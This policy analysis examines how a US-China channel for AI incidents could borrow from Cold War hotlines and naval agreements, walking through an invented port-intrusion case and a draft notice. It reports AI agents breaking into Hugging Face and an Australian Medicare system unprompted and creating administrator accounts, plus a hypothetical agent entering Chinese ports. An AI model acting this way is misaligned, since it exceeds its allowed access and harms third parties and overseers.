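A government can only pass on what developers tell it, so a channel between Washington and Beijing depends on the reporting rules inside each country. Karson and Koh call both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped, and warn that a government that knows too little about its own industry could confuse or mislead the other.

The European Union imposes the broadest reporting duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. The shortest is two days, for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

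California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The state office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to.

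China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, have the shortest deadlines. The operator of an ordinary network has four hours to report a relatively serious incident, and the operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. But these rules are about damage to the operator's own network, and do not clearly apply to a developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's.

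In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and about four more to send the email. A 15-day deadline starting at discovery would have brought the warning forward by only about two weeks, to late August.

Australia is now writing its own rules. A government review recommended that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misbehaving systems as well as break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The new laws could start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

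### Threats to the line itself

An AI incident might damage the means of explaining it, whereas a collision between two destroyers does not damage the telephone in the naval attaché's office. In *Lost Signals*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Murphy (2026) examines whether leaders can still trust the hotlines that governments built after the Cuban missile crisis and how new technologies threaten them.

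One danger is forgery, because software can now imitate a person's voice. The leaders' hotline between Washington and Beijing carries speech, but an impostor would have to get onto a protected line, which is difficult. An ordinary telephone call, such as the one the State Department made to the Soviet embassy during the attack on the *Liberty*, would be easier to fake, and an official who received that call today might reasonably want to check that it was real before passing it on. Messages on the encrypted text links between Washington and Moscow are harder to forge.

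A forger without access to the hotline could still release a convincing fake recording of a president ordering an attack, which could spread in public while the real message was being translated. Such fakes would add to the kind of confusion that two genuine letters from Khrushchev caused in October 1962.

Agents that spread through a telephone company or a government network could also cut off a hotline without anyone intending it. In July, agents used the software store at OpenAI so heavily that it crashed, though no one had set out to disable it. If a hotline failed in this way, any urgent notice would have to be sent by another route, as Armitage's message was on 11 September 2001.

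A government may distrust a communication line even if it still works. During the July incident, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the company's systems. A government that found something similar on its networks could not be sure who was reading its messages or whether they arrived unaltered.

### Time, embarrassment and doubt

Despite these differences, the people who must send the message face familiar pressures, the first of which is time. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, so it could describe the attack in detail on 16 July, four days before anyone knew who was behind it. A government under attack might know just as much as Hugging Face did and have only about two days to decide what to do, as Kennedy did in October 1962.

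OpenAI said it delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give the Australian agencies a full account once its investigation was complete. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Sources in Moscow gave much the same reason for the delay over the *Komsomolets* in 1989.

Embarrassment affected both the company and the government. Richard Marles, acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Once Australian officials knew about it, some worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The government later published its review's recommendations but not its findings. Tougher penalties may make companies more careful, but they also give a company that discovers an old break-in another reason to keep quiet, unless the law punishes silence more heavily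 than the break-in.

Doubt is harder to measure here because Australia had no reason to think OpenAI was an enemy. Even so, the Australian agency's staff and security testers spent two working days checking that the flaw described in OpenAI's email existed. They could do this because the flaw was in their own system, but OpenAI's claim that nobody had told the agent to break in rested on records that only OpenAI held.

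## What has been proposed for AI incidents, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed?

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. Each government described the channel in one sentence that did not say what counts as an incident or which office would answer messages. Researchers have been suggesting more detailed designs since 2021, most of which adapt a Cold War agreement or the US-China maritime talks.

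### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In a 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, based on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would cover military vehicles that operate without constant human control, mainly in the air and at sea. When a Soviet destroyer swerved towards an American ship in the 1960s, the American captain could assume that an officer had ordered it. If an uncrewed boat does the same, the captain cannot tell whether an officer ordered the turn, the software initiated it or the steering failed. Agreed rules of behaviour would make these vehicles easier to predict and leave less doubt about what their owners intended.

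Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that governments mark autonomous vehicles so that others can recognise them, and keep the vehicles out of certain areas. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created to study AI's effect on American security, took up the incidents agreement in its final report the same year.

Complaints about software might be easier to settle than complaints about pilots were in the 1980s. A navy could correct all its autonomous aircraft at once by changing their code, although a later update might unintentionally bring the old behaviour back.

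The proposal predates today's AI agents. It would not have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare website, because neither involved a military vehicle.

### Warnings about accidents and training runs

In 2024, Christian Ruhl proposed a dedicated line for AI and an AI incidents agreement that sets out when to use it. The proposal combines two Cold War models, the hotline and the Accidents Measures Agreement.

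The agreement would include notice of large training runs, the long stretches of computing that produce new models, similar to the duty to announce missile tests. Developers plan these runs well ahead, so officials would know when a notice was due without having to judge any danger.

However, a missile launch notice is easier to check than a notice about AI training, because the other side can watch the launch on its own radar. Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside a data centre. A training notice would also reveal what the sender was building, and it would come too early to explain an accident. Under Ruhl's scheme, Beijing might have known in July 2026 that a powerful American model was coming, but it would have needed a separate message to learn about the Hugging Face break-in.

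### A civilian channel and a standing dialogue

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, has worked on two designs. One, for the channel itself, is modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Civilian bodies would host the channel and sort incidents into three tiers. The two governments would not use it for disputes about who was behind an attack.

That last rule would stop the channel from filling up with accusations like Washington's election warning to Moscow in 2016. But a government harmed by an unexplained AI incident will probably want most to know whose system it was. The rule would have to allow it to ask that plainly, or the channel would carry notifications but little clarification.

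The other design is for regular meetings. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their main model. They give the dialogue four jobs:

1. Agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
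4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee smaller military and non-military groups, which would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would set up these groups in phases. Including industry would be a departure from the maritime talks, where officers discuss their own ships, but it fits the incidents of 2026, in which companies held nearly all the evidence.

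Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks support this only partly, since China suspended them over the 2022 Taiwan visit. The scope of their own plan is fairly wide, though, with four jobs that cover military and civilian AI as well as domestic regulation.

### Where the designers disagree

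| Proposal | Older agreement it copies | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Autonomous military vehicles |
| Ruhl, 2024 | Hotline and Accidents Measures Agreement | AI incidents and large training runs |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, channel | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | AI incidents in three tiers, without attribution disputes |
| Godek and Elmgren, dialogue | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Definitions, information, notices and reviews |

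The proposals differ on who should be in charge. Navies would naturally run an agreement on autonomous warships, as they did the 1972 agreement. Civilians would run the institute's channel, which makes sense if the most likely incident starts in a company's test environment. Godek and Elmgren would involve both civilians and military officers. This covers more cases, but an official with an unusual report would first have to decide which group should handle it.

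They also differ on whether to build a new line. Ruhl wants one, and Karson and Koh think the Defense Telephone Link is too slow for AI. Godek and Elmgren would adapt that link, the maritime talks and other defence contacts for military AI "in the physical world", such as drones and ships. Adapting them would save years of negotiation but make the new arrangement depend on lines that China has left unanswered.

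The main choice about scope is whether to cover only incidents or also advance notice of what each side is developing. Some Chinese experts favour starting small. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, one of them called a "sweeping cooperation framework" with the United States unrealistic and preferred narrow areas where both countries clearly face the same risk. Her examples included joint or parallel exercises, talks about terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She also warned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, the same danger the American designers have in mind.

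### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several other Chinese agencies played a supporting role, including the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator.

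In Geopolitechs' reading, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of national security and risk. If that difference persists, Chinese officials may be tempted to suspend the AI talks when relations sour, which is when the Americans would most want to use them.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the agreement of September 2026, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding the two countries had reached on AI. It was a statement of principle and created no communication line or office.

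The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to who had staffed them, and notes that the State Department's post for emerging technology also disappeared. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied.

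President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke about developing and governing AI for the common good and did not mention incidents.

### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Lonergan writes that at the meeting the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

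On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) reported in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi had finished their talks without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had earlier announced plans for an AI incident channel. Late that night, the White House listed the channel among the summit's results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing's list, published on 26 September in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included the AI talks and the channel as its seventh item.

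ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, which the table sets beside the Chinese.

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
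| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two sentences on the channel match almost word for word, so the negotiators probably agreed on the text together, and each government inserted its own term for the technology. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the new term, although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use it.

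The difference is probably harmless for now, because the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general. But many researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean an AI system far more capable than any human. An official who did not want to report an embarrassing accident could argue that an ordinary coding agent is not superintelligence. A written definition would rule out that argument, but neither government has published one.

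After its eight numbered items, the Chinese list ends by saying that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports the AI channel and the military work as separate results. The separation suggests that the governments did not see the AI channel as the main channel for military emergencies, but it does not settle whether an accident with a military AI system would count as an AI incident.

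### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the direct channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

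American descriptions of the trigger had changed twice in two months. In New York, before the summit, officials spoke of incidents that affected national security. The September text covers any "SI incident". Bessent's version covers only serious incidents involving a country's own models, if "its" has its natural meaning and refers to the government sending the alert.

Bessent's wording would suit the Medicare case, in which OpenAI found the break-in in its own records. It is a poor fit for the first days of the Hugging Face case, when nobody knew whose model had done the damage, so no government could have reported that its models were involved. Bessent did not describe a way for the injured side to ask the other about an incident.

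Bessent also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

China's state news agency reported only part of the speech. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, wrote that Bessent had spoken of a dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. They changed his "SI" to "artificial intelligence" and left out the alert channel and the testing of models. China had already publicly committed to the channel, so the omission may mean little. Still, the Americans expect prompt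 alerts and exchanges about testing, and China has not promised either in any text.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had expected the meeting to advance the AI dialogue. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Xi devotes one sentence to AI, calling for closer communication to guard against its risks and keep it always under human control. In the same report, Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The report does not mention the incident channel.

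Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. That plan could include the channel. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that day that the two governments still disagreed over AI chips and export controls.

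### What is public

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. They also had not announced a date for the November talks. The table covers the remaining points, drawing on texts and speeches from September to the Shenzhen meeting.

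| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; in Bessent's words, serious ones | A definition, a threshold, examples |
| Operators | Bessent worked on the plan for Washington | The office and staff at each end |
| Equipment | A "direct" channel, in Bessent's account | Whether it carries speech or text, and whether it uses an existing line |
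| Response time | Bessent expects alerts to be prompt | Any deadline for sending an alert or answering one |
| Questions | Nothing | Whether a government may ask about an incident it cannot explain |
| Military AI | A separate memorandum on military crises is due | Whether the AI channel covers military systems |
| Status | Agreed in September; on 10 November Bessent spoke of it as still being set up | An opening date |

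Governments sometimes settle such details in private, as they did with the code words of 1976, so a classified annex could already cover several of these questions. But companies would have to supply most of the facts about an AI incident, and their staff cannot follow a threshold they haven't been told about.

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says he thinks the central problem is the lack of shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. Without them, he argues, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two countries begin by exchanging a small amount of non-sensitive technical information, and he warns that distrust could slow even that.

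### Lonergan's assessment

Lonergan, writing between the two summits, cautions that the talks and the channel will not slow AI development in either country or change which is ahead, and that nobody will verify or enforce anything. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

By that standard, a continued AI race, which Lonergan expects, would not be a failure. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's current five-year plan aims at the "commanding heights" of science and technology. But she sees a shared interest, because both governments worry about AI systems that feed into decisions about nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Both sides therefore have a reason to want an explanation when a military system behaves strangely, so leaving military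 coverage unaddressed is a serious gap.

Lonergan also points out that Beijing judges AI partly by how it might affect the security of Communist Party rule. That could make "AI incident" hard to define even if both governments negotiate in good faith. If an American model started flooding Chinese websites with banned political material, officials in Beijing might well expect an urgent alert, while those in Washington might see nothing to report.

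## Which features of the four agreements would work after an unexplained AI incident?

When an AI system damages computers in another country, the victims may know about it hours before the company that runs the system does. A duty to notify doesn't help until whoever must report the incident knows about it. The most useful feature to copy from the Cold War agreements is therefore the right to ask for an explanation, provided that staff are on duty who can answer without waiting for a leader.

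### An invented case

The following events are invented. At 8 a.m. on a summer day in Shanghai (hour 0), 8 p.m. the previous day in Washington, an AI agent run by an American company gets into the computers that schedule ships and cranes at several ports in eastern China. Loading stops. The Chinese navy is exercising offshore, and an American destroyer is monitoring the exercise. At hour 3, Chinese responders trace the intruder to servers in the United States. At hour 9, the company notices what its agent is doing, and at hour 14, officials in Washington understand it.

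This timeline is generous to the company, since OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But for eleven hours, Chinese commanders know that something on American servers has attacked their ports, and nobody in Washington can tell them why. They may suspect an attempt to disrupt the exercise, or preparation for something worse. If they respond by sending uncrewed boats towards the destroyer, more can go wrong. Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance* warns that AI-enabled military systems used in retaliation may also fail, or provoke further escalation.

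Suppose Washington and Beijing have a working version of one Cold War agreement, adapted to AI incidents, and both answer their messages. The second assumption is optimistic, because Chinese officials have often refused American calls.

| Design | When a message could go | From whom | Saying what | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Hour 4; hour 15 | China's leader; the US president | "Are you attacking our ports?"; later, "A company's software did it" | Someone who can discuss the technical facts |
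| Accidents Measures Agreement | Hour 3; hour 14 | The Chinese government; the US government | Notice of interference and a request to explain it; later, the cause | A clear trigger, and any explanation before hour 14 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Hour 4 | The US Navy, through the Chinese naval attaché | The destroyer is only watching the exercise | Anything about the ports |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Hour 3; within the hour | Duty officers in Beijing; duty officers in Washington | Server addresses and times; then a receipt and a promise to search | A duty to answer, and leaders who read the reply |

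A hotline lets either leader write at any time and send the message in only minutes. But at hour 4 the president has no facts. He can ask his agencies, hear that none of them is attacking Chinese ports, and reply at hour 5 that the United States is not involved. Ten hours later he has to admit that an American company was. He never lied, but Beijing now has good reason to doubt his second message. He would do better to write that he is looking into it, but the existing line between the two leaders carries speech, which makes that harder.

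Under the 1971 design, China would have the first duty. Article 3 of the text published by the U.S. Department of State requires a government to report signs of interference with its own warning systems. An AI version would require the injured government to report interference with its important computers, which China could do at hour 3. China could also send the equivalent of ATOM 555, the code for requesting an explanation, which requires an urgent reply. Washington's duty would begin at hour 14, and only if officials thought the incident might lead to war. Officials in Washington might not think idle cranes met that test, though officials in Beijing might. The 1971 agreement also requires the owner of a weapon to make it harmless immediately. From hour 9, the company could stop its agent, before the government understood the problem.

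The naval design would help most with the ships. Its rules would keep the destroyer clear of the exercise and forbid both crews from aiming weapons at each other, so a nervous captain would have less to misread. The US Navy could explain what its destroyer was doing, but it could not speak for a software company, and the officer writing the message would probably know nothing about secret American cyber operations.

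Risk reduction centers could shorten the timetable. At hour 3 an officer in Beijing sends the server addresses and the times of the intrusion. It is 11 p.m. in Washington, but an officer on duty acknowledges the message and calls the firm that owns the servers, which can see which customer was using them. The company might then find its agent at hour 5 or 6 instead of hour 9. A question from Beijing would start this kind of comparison on the first night, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face made theirs only after a week. The 1987 agreement doesn't guarantee any of this, because it doesn't require anyone to answer an ad hoc message. Chinese responders might also hesitate to send the addresses, because doing so would show how much they had been able to detect.

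### A first notification

The American government should send its first notice before it understands the incident. The State Department's first call to the Soviet embassy about the *Liberty* is a good model. Foy Kohler made the call before he knew who had attacked the ship. According to the record in the Jewish Virtual Library's collection, he reported the torpedo hit, said the Americans were not sure of the exact location, and explained what their aircraft were doing.

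The draft below follows the same order and keeps the original hours of the invented case. It assumes that Beijing sent its question at hour 3 and that the company told the American office as soon as it noticed its agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | AI incident notice 1, sent at hour 10 (6 p.m. in Shanghai) |
| What we know | An AI agent run by an American company entered port systems in eastern China at about hour 0. The server addresses in your message match the company's records. |
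| What we do not know | Why the agent did this, whether it entered other systems, and whether anyone outside the company directed it. We have not finished asking our own agencies. |
| What we have stopped | Twenty minutes after hour 9, the company stopped the agent and disconnected its servers from the internet. It is still looking for other copies. |
| How you can check | Traffic from the addresses you sent should have ended at that minute. Tell us if it did not. |
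| Forces nearby | The American destroyer is watching your exercise and has no other task. |
| Next message | Hour 13, whether or not we know more |
| Whom to ask | The duty officer, at any hour, in Chinese or English. An engineer from the company is on call. |

At hour 10, a duty officer cannot truthfully rule out a secret operation, so the draft includes the sentence about American agencies, though government lawyers would probably want to delete it. A flat denial that later proved false would make every later notice less credible. The promise to write again at hour 13 matters almost as much as the facts, because it gives Chinese commanders a reason to wait three hours. The draft leaves out the names of the company and the model, which Beijing does not need that evening.

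Karson and Koh suggest that the two governments borrow from existing schemes, including the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents and the AI Incident Database. These would help officials agree on terms, but they are most useful for studying an incident afterwards. An officer who has to send a notice during the incident needs a shorter form. Governments can agree on the contents of a notice quickly when they are frightened. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) was adopted after Chernobyl and took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

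### The features, one by one

#### What carries over

**The right to ask** carries over best, but the agreement should also require the recipient to acknowledge a question within minutes and give a first reply within about an hour, even if the reply is that nobody knows yet. Karson and Koh's rule against disputes over attribution need not prevent a government from asking whether certain servers belong to an American company, since that is a question of fact. A victim who has noticed nothing, as in the Australian Medicare case, cannot use the right to ask, so it cannot replace a duty to notify.

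**Fixed formats** also carry over. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), published by the Federation of American Scientists, has a protocol that requires the two governments to agree on the scope and format of notices, and its main text lets them add new kinds of notice later. An AI format could likewise start small and grow. A fixed format would also help with translation. The U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* says that the center's officers translate notices from Russian, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Chinese is not on the list, so a form with the same fields in Chinese and English would save a night officer some work.

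The six code words of 1976 are a poorer model, because the negotiators could foresee most of the situations that mattered and nobody can do that for AI. One code for "urgent" might still be worthwhile. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a special crisis notice that the receiving system would flag at once, so staff would know to alert the rest of their government.

#### What needs changing

**The duty to notify** needs a different trigger. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which a system endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. The stopped cranes might not qualify. Bessent's plan covers "serious AI incidents", according to a summary in The Straits Times, so an official would also have to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. But a very broad trigger would produce too many notifications. The AI Incident Database already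 has thousands of entries, according to an article in Lawfare, and few of them would interest a foreign government.

A list of protected systems, such as ports, power grids, hospitals and military networks, would work better than a general test of how serious an incident is, because an engineer can often check whether a system is on the list but cannot judge the risk of war. If an AI system entered a listed system abroad without permission, its home government would have to give notice. The deadline would have to run from when the AI company learned of the intrusion, which would require a domestic law as well as an international agreement.

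**Staff who can send messages without seeking approval** are essential in the first hours, but governments would have to limit what they may say. Officials can approve a missile launch notice in advance, but not an explanation of an accident. They can still approve a few sentences, so that a duty officer could always confirm receipt, report that a search had begun, state what the company had shut down and give the time of the next message. Anything about intent would go to a senior official.

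This would be a larger change for Beijing. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is unused to routine messages without constant oversight by superiors. Chinese officials try above all to avoid blame for a mistake, according to a researcher cited in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with a Berkeley research group. An officer who has to tell his superiors that a Chinese model has broken into an American hospital therefore has a strong reason to wait for someone else to do it.

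Karson and Koh suggest getting round this by using the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, which they think could pass notices to technical staff without first sending them up the political chain. They also favour it because it is close to senior leaders, but that closeness could just as easily make its staff wait for instructions. For the United States, they suggest that the State Department lead, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center is the government's main point of contact with the leading AI developers, so its staff would know which engineer to call. China has some practice with regular notices through an agreement with Russia to exchange them before missile launches.

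**Routine traffic** needs a new source because no AI treaty generates notices as New START did. The two sides could easily copy the practice of testing the line every two hours. They could also report software flaws after repairing them, keep contact lists up to date, and run drills by sending each other notices about invented incidents. Drills would be the most useful of these. Gottemoeller and Zhukov want a receiving office to pick up messages and get them to the right agencies quickly. A drill can measure how long each step takes, while a count of messages sent wouldn't show much about either.

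**The direct line to leaders** should be used later in the day, because in the first hours the president would mostly be guessing. Once Washington understands the incident at hour 14, he can make promises that no duty officer can, such as keeping American ships away from the ports for a week. Making such a promise personally can also give it more weight.

**The yearly private review** is worth keeping, but the two sides should also meet within a month or so of each serious incident, because by the yearly meeting the company may have replaced the model that caused the trouble. Godek and Elmgren include a review after each incident in their plan. A narrow subject would help too, as it helped the American and Soviet navies at the start. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each, because naval staffs were discussing a practical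 problem away from political attention.

The American and Chinese militaries' existing working group on crisis communication might take on part of this work. It met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Like the maritime talks, the group depends on the two presidents staying on good terms, and it is poorly suited to questioning a software company.

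#### What fails

**Rules of conduct** would not have stopped the agent in the invented case. A captain who knows a rule can obey it, but this agent entered Chinese ports even though the company never told it to, and another rule agreed with Beijing would not have made it more obedient.

Horowitz and Scharre make a better case for rules on autonomous military vehicles in their CNAS paper, arguing that other countries can see whether a drone follows the rules even though they cannot read its code. They also want self-enforcing rules, which would hurt whichever side broke them. Neither idea helps much at the ports, because Chinese responders can watch everything the agent does and it still looks like an attack.

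Rules for the people who run agents are more promising. These could require companies to keep records for a fixed period and show that they can shut their agents down. Companies could also attach a contact address to whatever their agents send over the internet, much as Horowitz and Scharre would put markings on autonomous vehicles. This would help after simple accidents, but not after a case like Hugging Face, where the agents worked partly through other people's accounts. The old rules for warships would still be useful during an AI incident without changes.

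### Would a rival believe that it was an accident?

At hour 14, Washington can finally explain what happened, and Beijing has to decide whether to believe it. Washington would call the attack an accident whether or not it was one. The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Governments know things about themselves that their rivals do not, and they often have reasons to misrepresent them. A rival therefore learns little from a statement that a government could make just as easily if it were lying. A signal is more credible if a dishonest sender would find it damaging or difficult to copy.

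Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments would both deny it, a denial leaves their estimate at 50 per cent. Washington then offers the company's records, which Chinese officials think an innocent government would do 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, their estimate falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 20 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the value of a signal depends on how much more likely an honest government is to send it than a dishonest one.

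Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who tips his wings to show another pilot the missiles underneath. The other pilot believes the signal because he can see the missiles. Nobody can see how software will behave, so a signal about it is only useful if the sender has strong reasons to be truthful. They also warn that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands can be at least as dangerous as no signal.

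*Speed* makes a report only a little more convincing, because a guilty government could write its excuse before the attack and send it within the first hour. A message that arrived before the company could have known anything would look suspicious. A quick report is more convincing when it comes before any accusation, because the sender has then admitted something the other side might never have discovered.

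*Logs*, the records that computers keep of their own activity, are better evidence because Chinese responders can check them against their own. They can pick a minute of the intrusion that they have not described to anyone, ask for the American logs of it and compare the two. A match shows that the logs are genuine, but it is weaker evidence of motive, because an agent ordered to attack the port would leave the same traces there as one that had got in without orders. The company's instructions to its agent would help to distinguish these cases, but only the company has them.

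Chinese responders can also see a *shutdown*, since the traffic should stop at the minute Washington gives. This shows that the Americans can now control the agent, but not that the previous fourteen hours of attacks were unintended, since a government that can stop an attack could also have started it. The shutdown is more persuasive if the company also suspends a product that earns it money, because a government covering up an attack would have to persuade the company to accept that loss.

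*Help with repair* is probably the hardest of these for a guilty government to fake. If the Americans explain how the agent got in, China can close that route, and an intelligence service would be reluctant to give up a route that worked. An innocent government may also hesitate if its own spies use the same flaw.

*A record of honest reports* takes the longest to build. If Washington had reported small accidents for years, including some that Beijing would never have found, one false report would put that record at risk. The new channel has no record yet. Trust was low on both sides before the September summit, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by a former American diplomat. Chinese state media were accusing Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

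Even friendly governments may doubt each other's accident reports. Two days after Israel apologised for attacking the *Liberty*, Eugene Rostow of the State Department told the Israeli ambassador that the United States could find "no satisfactory explanation" for the attack, according to the Office of the Historian. But the Americans could stop looking for an unknown enemy without accepting Israel's account of its motives. Similarly, Beijing in the invented case could remain suspicious for months, as long as it had enough facts on the first day to hold its fire.

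### Objections

A government could use an accident report to cover a real attack, as it already can with a press statement. A notice with fixed fields makes the lie riskier, because the sender has to give times, report a shutdown and name an engineer who will take questions, and the other side can check some of this. A determined attacker could still work through a real company, produce genuine logs and gain several hours while the victim hesitated. The victim should therefore treat a notice as a reason to delay retaliation, but not defensive measures such as China blocking the American servers at hour 3.

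Shoker and colleagues also warn that, with three major military powers, one may have an incentive to exploit crisis messages between the other two. A third government could rent servers in the United States, use them to attack a Chinese port, and wait for the two countries to quarrel. A quick American apology would then be a mistake, which is another reason for the first notice to list what the sender does not know.

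A notice need not expose every secret, because some details can wait. When Kohler telephoned the Soviet embassy in 1967, he called the *Liberty* "an auxiliary ship", as did a secret American report excerpted in Jewish Virtual Library's *The USS Liberty Incident*. The ship gathered intelligence, but Kohler could explain the aircraft without saying so. An AI notice can likewise leave out what a model can do. How the agent broke in is harder to withhold, because the victim needs that information for repairs.

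Shoker and colleagues point to industries that share accident reports by removing names, signing confidentiality agreements or using a trusted third party. Confidentiality agreements would do little between the US and China because no court could enforce them. Engineers from a country that both governments trusted might be able to compare the logs, but the governments would have to choose that country before the emergency.

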